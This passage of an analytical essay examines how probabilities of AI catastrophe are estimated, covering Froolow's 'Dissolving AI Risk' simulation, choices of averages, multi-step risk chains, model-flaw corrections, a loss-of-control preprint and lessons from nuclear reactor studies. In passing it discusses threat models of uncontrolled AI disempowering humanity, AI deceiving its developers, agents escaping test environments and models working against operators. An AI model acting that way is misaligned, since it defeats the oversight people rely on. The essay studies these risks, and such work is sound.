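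They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which risks deserve attention first. That is reasonable for large differences within a scenario, but the apparent falls show that even the direction of a change can depend on how wide someone drew a range. The distributions also describe uncertainty about average yearly damage, so a 5% chance that this average exceeds $10 billion is different from a 5% chance of a year with more than $10 billion in damage.

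### Score error compared with expert disagreement

SaferAI's pilot study allows a rough comparison between errors in a score and disagreement about what the score means. In it, Murray and colleagues started from a 25% chance that criminals without AI succeed in creating and deploying malware. They reported a 40% to 65% chance for criminals using a model that saturates Cybench.

Suppose two experts' estimates both rise in a straight line with the score, from 25% at a score of zero to 40% for one expert and 65% for the other at a score of 100%. The observed score is 55%, with the sampling interval of 40% to 69% calculated earlier. The last column assumes that four steps all respond to the score in this way, and that each error affects all four in the same direction.

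| What varies | Chance of success at one step | Highest product of four steps divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|
| The score, from 40% to 69%, with experts at the midpoint | 36% to 44% | 2.2 |
| The expert's view, with the score at exactly 55% | 33% to 47% | 4.0 |

On these assumptions, the experts' disagreement matters more than sampling error. Using their individual answers for the hardest task, which were 38–75%, would widen the range for one step to 32–53%.

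Systematic errors can be larger than sampling error. If better elicitation raised the score from 55% to 91%, the midpoint estimate for one step would rise by about 10 percentage points, close to the 14-point gap between the two experts in the table. That 36-point gain in the score is about as large as the smallest gap between the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses. The straight line is also doubtful, because one group's estimates in the pilot rose sharply on the last two tasks. If that group is right, an error in the score matters more near the top of the benchmark than near the bottom.

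A more precise score would therefore help, but most of the disagreement would remain. The gain would probably be even smaller for quantities such as the number of attackers, on which the experts in the larger study differed far more than they did on probabilities.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" argument

The essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) makes the best-known argument that uncertainty about individual steps should make people less worried about AI. Its author, a health economist who writes as Froolow, entered it in a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund that had put the risk at about 15%. The essay covers only catastrophes in which an AGI that nobody can control permanently disempowers humanity.

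Froolow used a chain of six steps from a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the risk of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% and later raised his estimate to about 10%. The steps include whether safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether a misbehaving system could gain enough power to overcome human resistance. Froolow asked readers of three online communities interested in AI risk for a probability at each step, assuming that someone builds AGI. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%.

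The simulation then drew one person's answer for each step at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to study why we see no alien civilisations. The geometric mean of Froolow's results was a 1.6% risk, which the essay presents as the best estimate. About half of the results were below 3%, but about 5% were 50% or more.

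Low answers have such a strong effect because high ones cannot compensate for them. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% does not raise the product. To check that wide disagreement caused the effect, Froolow replaced the survey answers with Carlsmith's own figures, varied by no more than 1%, and the results stayed close to Carlsmith's original answer.

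The argument depends heavily on drawing each step independently. Suppose 10% of respondents give a very low answer at each of six steps. If the simulation draws each step separately, 47% of its results will contain at least one very low answer. But if the same pessimistic or optimistic outlook shapes all of a person's answers, the very low answers may come from the same 10% of people at every step, and only 10% of respondents believe that the risk is very low.

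Froolow acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated, but doubts that the problem is fatal. In a later comparison by Froolow, mixing answers from different people gave a mean risk of about 9.6%, while multiplying each person's own six answers gave about 17%. The geometric mean also rose, from 1.6% to 2.3%. The correlations in the survey substantially raised the mean, but the gap between the mean and the geometric mean was much larger.

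### Which average should a decision use?

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the facts make the probability of a catastrophe 0.1%, and a 40% chance that they make it 20%. The median is 0.1%. The mean is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 20%, or about 8%. The geometric mean, calculated from odds as forecasters often do, is about 0.9%. (The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and a geometric mean averages their logarithms.)

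Only the mean gives the right answer for someone who has to act now and cannot find out which case is true. An insurer with a hundred independent risks of this kind should expect about eight of them to end in disaster, and would soon go bankrupt if it charged premiums based on 0.1% or 0.9%. More formally, suppose a safeguard removes a fraction r of a risk with probability p and loss L. Its expected benefit is

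benefit = mean of p × r × L

This formula does not include the spread of p. For a $1 trillion loss, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth up to $48 billion at Froolow's mean of 9.6%, but only $8 billion at the geometric mean of 1.6%.

The 1.6% figure also cannot be the mean of Froolow's results. If 5% of the simulated results have a risk of at least 50%, those results alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the mean. Uncertainty about independent steps lowers the median and the geometric mean of their product but not the mean, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means.

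The essay uses an example from the blogger Scott Alexander to argue for using distributions rather than means. If God tossed a coin to create either ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see none. The example works because the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to whether we will see any. But when the uncertain quantity is itself a probability of catastrophe, its mean is the overall probability that a catastrophe will happen.

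The case for a geometric mean is stronger when the spread comes from people's opinions. Suppose two forecasters with different information put the same event at 1% and 0.01%. Their arithmetic mean is about 0.5%, and it would barely change if the second forecaster had said one in a million. The geometric mean is 0.1%, which gives weight to the second forecaster's confidence. That is useful if the confidence reflects real evidence, but if the forecaster is overconfident, one careless answer can pull the estimate far down.

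Much of the dispute is therefore about what the 42 answers represent. Froolow describes the results as possible worlds, in which case the arithmetic mean is the right average for a decision. Someone who sees them as noisy opinions about a single probability could reasonably combine them with a geometric mean, but should still use the arithmetic mean for any uncertainty about the probability that remains.

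*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which builds an interactive model from Carlsmith's chain, represents the differences between experts as a distribution. The median estimate among reviewers of Carlsmith's report was 9.15%. In a distribution fitted to their answers, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% above 27%. The article warns against looking only at the median outcome, human survival, when most of the concern is about the tail. But it also questions whether any single probability calculated from such different opinions is credible enough to use for expected values. That is a fair objection to false precision, though a decision-maker who rejects the mean still has to choose how much to spend on safeguards.

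The mean risk isn't enough to guide a decision when someone can learn more before acting. In the 60/40 example, suppose a safeguard costs $30 billion and would completely prevent a $1 trillion loss. At a mean risk of 8%, it is worth buying. But if a study could first show which case is true, the buyer could skip the safeguard in the low-risk case and accept an expected loss of $1 billion there. That would save about $17 billion on average, so the study would be worth up to that amount. This supports Froolow's advice to find out whether the risk is high or low and to prepare a different strategy for each. In the survey, the most informative question was whether people could contain a misbehaving AGI.

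Compounding the mean risk for one year over many years also gives the wrong answer. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.1% or 10%, with equal probability, and stays the same every year. The mean is about 5%. Treating each year as a separate 5% risk gives a 40% chance of catastrophe within ten years. The correct figure is 33%, the average of 1% in the low-risk case and 65% in the high-risk case.

### Long chains and alternative paths

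A long chain can make a risk look small simply because it has many steps. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, and twelve give 7%. If an analyst splits one step into two, the probabilities of the two parts should multiply to the original probability. But people may give each part a cautious-sounding 80% without considering what the earlier steps imply. A model that has overcome several serious obstacles is probably more capable than expected, so the probability of the next step should often be higher than it first seems.

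Froolow tested part of this concern by merging steps that might be redundant, which reduced the number of steps from six to four. Very low results became less common, but the geometric mean hardly changed. The test used the same survey answers, so it could not show whether people would have answered differently if asked about four steps from the start.

Leaving out alternatives has a larger effect. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, which gives about 6%. If attackers have a second, independent method for each step that works equally often, each step succeeds 75% of the time, and the whole attack succeeds 32% of the time. For m independent paths to the same harm, the combined probability is

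P(at least one path succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₘ)

If five independent paths each have a 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 23%. It could be as low as 5% if they all depend on the same conditions. Shared errors make it more likely that every necessary step in a chain will succeed, but less likely that at least one of several paths will.

Repeated attempts have the same effect as extra paths. Froolow points out that Carlsmith's chain considers only one AGI, although people who contain one system may still have to contain the next. If each of twenty systems had an independent 2% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be 33%.

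A more detailed structure can also lower an estimate. A deliberately simple example in *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* starts with a 30% chance that AGI is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds it if it is, which gives a 24% chance that it is built. The essay then adds a 60% chance that incentives to build it are present. If AGI is feasible, the chance that someone builds it is 90% with incentives and 5% without them, so the total falls to 17%. The original 80% was based on an unstated assumption that the incentives would probably be present.

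The essay's full Bayesian network gives a 1.68% probability of AI catastrophe by 2070 and 6.53% by 2100. Assuming that someone has built AGI by 2070 raises the 2070 figure to 5.32%. These numbers rest on existing expert estimates and the author's assumptions, so the closeness of 1.68% to Froolow's 1.6% is weak support for either figure. The support is weaker still because Froolow's figure has no end date and assumes that AGI exists.

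## What if the risk model itself is wrong?

A risk model can start from accurate inputs and still give a wrong answer. It may leave out a path to the harm, connect the steps wrongly or contain an arithmetic mistake. The published range around its result usually accounts for uncertainty in the inputs but not for these errors.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a risk report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe, A the event that the argument is sound, and ¬A the event that it is flawed. The probability that matters is then

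P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

Suppose a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the report's argument contains a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and about nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

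A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers never reach that point, so the true rate of serious flaws is probably higher. They divide the possible flaws into three kinds:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

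Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

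Long arguments offer more opportunities for error. A safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used about 30 steps to estimate that the risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, far larger than the estimated risk. The analysis did have a flaw, which two researchers noticed after the collider had run for five years. It counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be here to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected calculation still gave a risk below one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

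The formula's weak point is P(X | ¬A), the risk if the argument fails, because there is rarely any data on it. In the one-in-a-million example, changing that figure from one in 100,000 to one in ten raises the total from about one in a million to about one in 1,000. A reasonable starting point is the risk someone would have estimated without seeing the argument.

Critics have objected that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. In their main example, even if there were a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the remaining 10% would raise a stated risk of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

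Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are much higher than these. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point in response to the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could justify any precaution. When the stated risk is 10%, a one in a thousand chance of a flaw makes almost no difference. The formula matters more for claims that a risk is negligible, such as the argument that a model cannot escape control because it failed a test of whether it could copy itself. The risk then depends almost entirely on how likely the test was to miss that ability, and on what the model could do if the test missed it.

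### A narrow interval around 12.8%

A preprint posted in June 2026, without peer review, estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is very narrow for an event with no precedent because of how the model works.

The model has six threats, including AI that seeks power, AI that deceives its developers and people who misuse AI. Each threat has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. For power-seeking, the starting probability is 18%, and the three barriers (safety audits, international rules and limits on computing power) fail 50%, 55% and 40% of the time. Multiplying these four numbers gives 2%. The most likely values for all six threats add up to 12.4%. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws each input separately from a range based on published expert views, and the interval is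 the middle 90% of 1,000 results.

The interval therefore reflects only the uncertainty that comes from varying each input separately within its range. High draws for some inputs mostly cancel low draws for others. Running a million simulations instead of 1,000 would estimate the ends of the interval more precisely but would not widen it.

In the preprint's own sensitivity test, moving all six starting probabilities to the low or high ends of their ranges, with the barriers unchanged, shifts the result to 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the 90% interval. Setting every threat and barrier to its most favourable value gives about 4%, and setting them all to their least favourable gives 30%. Such extremes are unlikely, but errors in these inputs are probably correlated.

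Changes to the model's structure have similar effects. Limits on computing power are a barrier against three of the six threats, and in the model governments enforce them worldwide, though imperfectly. Without that barrier, the central total rises from 12.4% to 21%. Adding a seventh threat of average size would instead raise the 12.4% by about two percentage points, putting it above the top of the interval.

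The inputs are also less reliable than the interval suggests. According to the preprint's notes, many of the figures appear in no source and were inferred from general remarks. The preprint presents its agreement with expert estimates as support, but some agreement was almost guaranteed because many of its inputs came from the same experts, including Joe Carlsmith, whose chain of steps Froolow reused.

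With a stated risk of this size, allowing for a flawed model can move the estimate in either direction. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the preprint's model is badly wrong. If the risk would then be 1%, the overall estimate falls to about 7%. If it would be 50%, the estimate rises to about 31%.

### What happened with nuclear power

Nuclear engineers faced the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they tried to estimate the chance of a reactor core melting. No commercial reactor had yet suffered a melt. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Hanauer, one of the people consulted: "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

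The study, known as WASH-1400, appeared in October 1975. Its team used event trees, which trace the possible consequences of an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. According to the press release, a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. The study stated that its results were uncertain by a factor of 5.

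After complaints from Congress, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) appointed seven people, including both critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small. They blamed poor data, weak statistics and the treatment of failures with a common cause. Interviewed on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he thought Norman Rasmussen, who had led the study, agreed.

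One calculation shows how a precise number can obscure an arbitrary choice. The team was estimating the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail. A single rod had about a one in 10,000 chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the probability of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If one failure in a hundred disabled all the rods, it would be one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of the two, one in a billion. The ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher, and Lewis and colleagues found no good reason for the team's choice.

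A later industry-sponsored report, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, took a different view of the direction of the error. It concluded that WASH-1400 had most likely overstated the average risk by a factor of 12, but also that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. People could therefore disagree about whether reactors were safer than WASH-1400 claimed and still agree that it was overconfident.

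In January 1979 the NRC announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable. But the statement, which its chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, supported wider use of the study's method. Staff could use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, provided they took the criticisms into account. Lewis and colleagues had recommended much the same, because an error that affects every sequence equally changes the total but not the ranking.

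Operating experience then provided some checks on WASH-1400. Lewis and colleagues described a test that found the emergency shutdown system at a German reactor out of order. This was one failure in 659 reactor-years, counting US and foreign plants. If each such failure lasts two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the system has about a 6 in 100,000 chance of being unavailable when needed, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure. This is weak evidence against the study, because even if its figure were right, there would have been about a 20% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

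Two months after the NRC's statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A stuck valve had let coolant escape, and operators misunderstood what was happening. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. The study's account of how accidents happen therefore held up better than its stated precision. One accident could do little to settle the overall probability, because one melt in roughly 700 reactor-years is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from one in 130 to one in 28,000 per reactor per year.

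The NRC later produced an updated study of five plants, and in 1989 it set up a special committee to review the draft. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains that engineers can also use risk models to assess how serious a real fault was, such as a broken emergency pump. According to the NRC, such models now play a major role in regulation, alongside engineering judgement.

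### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is probably that a large, careful study by qualified people can still give ranges that are much too narrow. The limits on completeness also apply to AI risk models. Lewis and colleagues considered it impossible to list every accident sequence, so they asked analysts to show that the omitted ones add little to the risk. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence in a probability far below the limit set by experience. AI researchers trying to show that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely have the same problem.

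Other features of the nuclear case do not apply to AI. Many of a reactor's pumps, valves and pipes have failure records from other industries. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that reactors in US Navy submarines provided the best experience available to the first designers of nuclear power plants, though Lewis and colleagues called the relevance of some 2,000 reactor-years of naval experience questionable. Most steps in an AI catastrophe have no comparable record.

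Failure rates from accidents, such as valve failures in a plant, are a poor guide to the risk from attackers, because attackers search for weaknesses. Suppose a company has ten ways into its network, and each has a 5% chance of being unprotected. A random fault that affects one of them has a 5% chance of hitting an unprotected one, while an attacker who tries all ten has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. An AI system working against its operators could search in the same way, so accident rates would be a poor guide to that risk too.

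Finally, reactors of one design run for decades, so evidence about them builds up each year, while developers replace AI models within months. Even among reactors, small design differences mattered. WASH-1400 examined two plants in detail and applied the results to about a hundred, although many lacked an automatic pump shutdown that cut the calculated chance of one type of melt by a factor of ten. A risk model built around one AI system may need similar corrections for its successor, and analysts will have little time to work them out.

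### Checking a model without a catastrophe

Analysts normally validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw no way to do this for AI catastrophes. A model can't be shown to be accurate without testing it against outcomes, but these are the outcomes it is meant to prevent. The workshop did not resolve this problem and turned to partial checks. Jackson and colleagues admit that validation is among the least developed parts of the field, and their admission is more credible because several of them build such models themselves.

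Participants also worried that many current estimates may be lower bounds on the total risk, because analysts can model only a few of the ways AI might cause harm. Such estimates can help identify the main dangers, but they are a poor basis for declaring a system safe. However, they are lower bounds only if the estimates for the modeled harms are not too high, and the survey on computer worms shows that they can be.

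Adding detail is not an easy solution, because each new input might be related to every existing one. A model with 5 inputs has 10 pairs that might be related, and one with 10 inputs has 45. The loss-of-control preprint calculates its 12.8% from 23 inputs, which form 253 pairs, and treats all the inputs as unrelated. Workshop participants doubted that current data could support very detailed models and warned that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy.

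Investigators can partly check a risk model by using it to predict smaller events that happen more often. In the ransomware example, criminals who have already broken into a network have about an 11% chance of completing the attack, so the model would predict about 11 completed attacks if investigators followed 100 such break-ins. Chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 5 or more than 17, so a count of 40 would show that something in the later steps was wrong. The worm survey's baseline answers failed a similar check against the historical record.

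Near misses can serve the same purpose if analysts write down beforehand how many they expect. Paté-Cornell gives the example of BP's 2010 disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, where the crew had ignored several earlier near misses because none had ended in catastrophe. For AI, a risk model could predict how often agents will escape a test environment and how often they will then reach outside systems. Accurate predictions would support those parts of the model but provide little evidence about the last step, from a contained incident to a catastrophe, which is usually the most uncertain.

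Researchers can also test single steps of a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest running randomised trials of uplift and comparing the results with the model's estimates before adding them to the model, since an estimate can't be tested against data already used to make it. For example, a model built on the specialists' forecasts would have needed correcting after the laboratory trial with novices. But a model could still omit the path that an attacker actually takes, even if every step passed its test.

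Where no outside data exists, analysts can at least test whether a model is stable. They can vary each input to see which ones change the result, or check whether the most important inputs stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. The workshop regarded these tests as measures of quality, but not as proof that a model is correct. A stable model can still be wrong, as the preprint's narrow interval suggests.

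Participants were more positive about having several teams build models with different structures. Ord and colleagues' formula can be used to estimate the benefit. In the one-in-a-million example, suppose a second argument supports the same figure and also has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both arguments fail is one in 10,000, and the total risk falls from 11 in a million to 1.1 in a million. If both arguments depend on the same mistaken assumption, the total risk stays at 11 in a million. Two AI risk models based on the same benchmark and the same experts' judgments are closer to the second case.

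The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, used this approach in a single document. It argued first that any tiny black holes would evaporate, then that any that did not evaporate would be unlikely to lose their electric charge. Finally, it argued that if both claims were wrong, dangerous black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Each later argument covers the possibility that the previous one fails, and the last relies more on observation than on theories of how black holes decay.

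Jackson and colleagues point to weather forecasting, where researchers average many models and give more weight to those with a better record. This is harder with models of AI catastrophe because nobody can score them the way forecasters score theirs every day, so the weights would have to come from judgement. Rankings may be more useful than averages. Two models' estimates of expected damage might differ tenfold while the same safeguard reduces it most in both. If the rankings differ too, comparing the models' assumptions can show which one is responsible and what researchers should test next.

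## Should the result be a probability, a range or no number at all?

In public debate about AI risk, people mostly give a single percentage, often for the chance of human extinction by some date. Some critics want governments to ignore such figures because nobody can check them against outcomes. Many forecasters think a rough number is still better than a vague phrase, and some risk analysts prefer to report a range.

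### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to governments using these forecasts, because governments have to justify burdensome restrictions to people who reasonably disagree. They don't object to forecasting as research or as a help to private companies. A forecaster could persuade a sceptic with past cases, a tested theory or a good track record, but they argue that none of these exists for extinction caused by AI.

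Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. For AI risk, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Even a long record of past events may not give a reliable probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal takes a data set of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But this extrapolation goes seven powers of ten beyond data that cover about three. If the trend curved slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand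 times lower.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that having a reference class is a matter of degree, so their argument is weaker for smaller disasters that have happened before, such as ransomware attacks and computer worms.

When there are no past cases, a tested theory can sometimes support a probability estimate. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help to show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and politics, for which no such theory exists. Carlsmith's chain of steps relies on judgements as inputs, even though it resembles a derivation from theory.

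### Can a track record identify the best forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a track record can't settle the matter either. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster G knows them too but never gives a figure below 1%. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of beating G on this score.

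The number is so large partly because F and G forecast different events, and luck in those events hides the small difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel, as it does when two AI models attempt the same benchmark tasks, and about 140,000 forecasts would be enough. If every event had a true chance below 1%, about 1,400 would be enough. Someone who gave a 1% chance to events whose true chance is one in a million would look wrong after about 300 of them had failed to happen.

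Overestimates of rare events are therefore detectable when there are many comparable events to forecast. No one has 300 independent questions that resemble AI extinction, so this argument too depends mainly on the lack of a reference class.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. The logarithmic score may also raise estimates, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that happens. Under this score, a forecaster with a wide range of estimates should report the mean, which can be far above the median. But the mean is the right figure for someone who has to act now, as discussed earlier, so the effect of the scoring isn't necessarily an error.

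### The forecasters' reply

Forecasters answer that a decision relies on a probability even when nobody states one. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, says that decision-makers already rely on implicit forecasts, both their own and other people's. *Big Bang, Low Bar* makes a similar point about the space shuttle *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against its launch had no large statistical trials, but NASA still had to choose, and doing nothing was one of the options.

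Narayanan and Kapoor's own conclusions illustrate the reply, since they write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that if the risk is so uncertain, nobody can be confident in that claim either. They answer such objections by placing the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. People can accept that principle about who must justify a policy without agreeing on how large the risk is, but it does nothing to reduce the harm if the risk turns out to be high.

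A number also makes a disagreement visible. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as evidence that people interpret the same numbers very differently. But the example also supports the forecasters, because without the number nobody would have known how much risk she considered compatible with optimism.

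Stated probabilities can be close to meaningless. titotal describes a survey in which the median member of the public put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 2%. When the researchers gave the same people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for odds of "1 in X", the median fell to 1 in 30 million. The two medians differ by a factor of 600,000, so at least one must be very wrong. The respondents were college graduates rather than specialists, so the effect may be smaller on an expert panel.

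### What discussion did to a 250-fold gap

If disagreement came mainly from misunderstanding, discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to do this in April and May 2023. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked for eight weeks with eleven specialists who were concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

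The sceptics' median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The ratio between the medians fell from 250 to about 170, and many participants said that something other than the arguments they had heard changed their minds. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement.

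The organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so the gap is weak evidence of how far specialists disagree in general. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, an eightfold difference. Individuals within each group differed by far more than that.

The two groups also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities mattered little, because both groups already thought AI had about a 90% chance of outperforming people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100.

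The two groups disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived. The groups gave similar chances of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, at 30% for sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

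Small changes of mind are common in projects of this kind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in them, and about 34% reported some change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Direct evidence seems to change minds more than argument does, since forecasts of outbreak risk moved much closer together after the laboratory trial with novices. The sceptics in the AI project said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. The Hugging Face incident is a demonstration of this general kind, so asking the same people again would be a useful test of that claim.

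### How accurate have forecasters been about AI?

Forecasters say the other advantage of numbers is that they can be scored, and some scores are now available. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172 in the 2022 tournament. On four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and domain experts 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had considered 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

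Participants expected cheaper green hydrogen and more carbon capture than the world achieved, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

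Forecasters predicted benchmark results more accurately in a later survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of them early in AI careers and worried about the risks, who predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025.

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified score | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
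| OSWorld score (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench score | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "high" | "Medium" | 30% chance | It did |

The largest error in the benchmark forecasts was on Cybench, the test most relevant to cyber risk. The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect, but forecasters were predicting scores on a faulty version that Epoch later corrected, not mathematical ability. Forecasts of effects outside the tests were worse, though the starting figure for revenue was out of date and the weapons rating is OpenAI's own judgement, not a measurement of harm.

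The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that a newer panel's median forecasts for benchmarks were again low, but its members disagreed widely. A quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on one set of hard programming problems by 2030.

Forecasters can be scored on AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this and favour forecasts of clearly defined milestones. But the scores don't yet help in judging estimates of extinction risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so choosing the most accurate forecasters wouldn't favour either high or low estimates.

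### Belief and plausibility

A probability of 25% can be based on excellent evidence or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes numbers that distinguish these cases.

Lohn illustrates them with a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and know nothing about the other three. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which he calls belief. At least two sides are blank, so at most four can have a star, and its plausibility is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the ones you have seen, the probability is 1/3.

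For a catastrophe, Lohn asks an expert for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Then

belief = C

plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

| Evidence [C, N, I] | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The die [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 17% | 33% | 67% |
| Well-informed expert [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
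| Mostly ignorant expert [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 25% | 99.7% |

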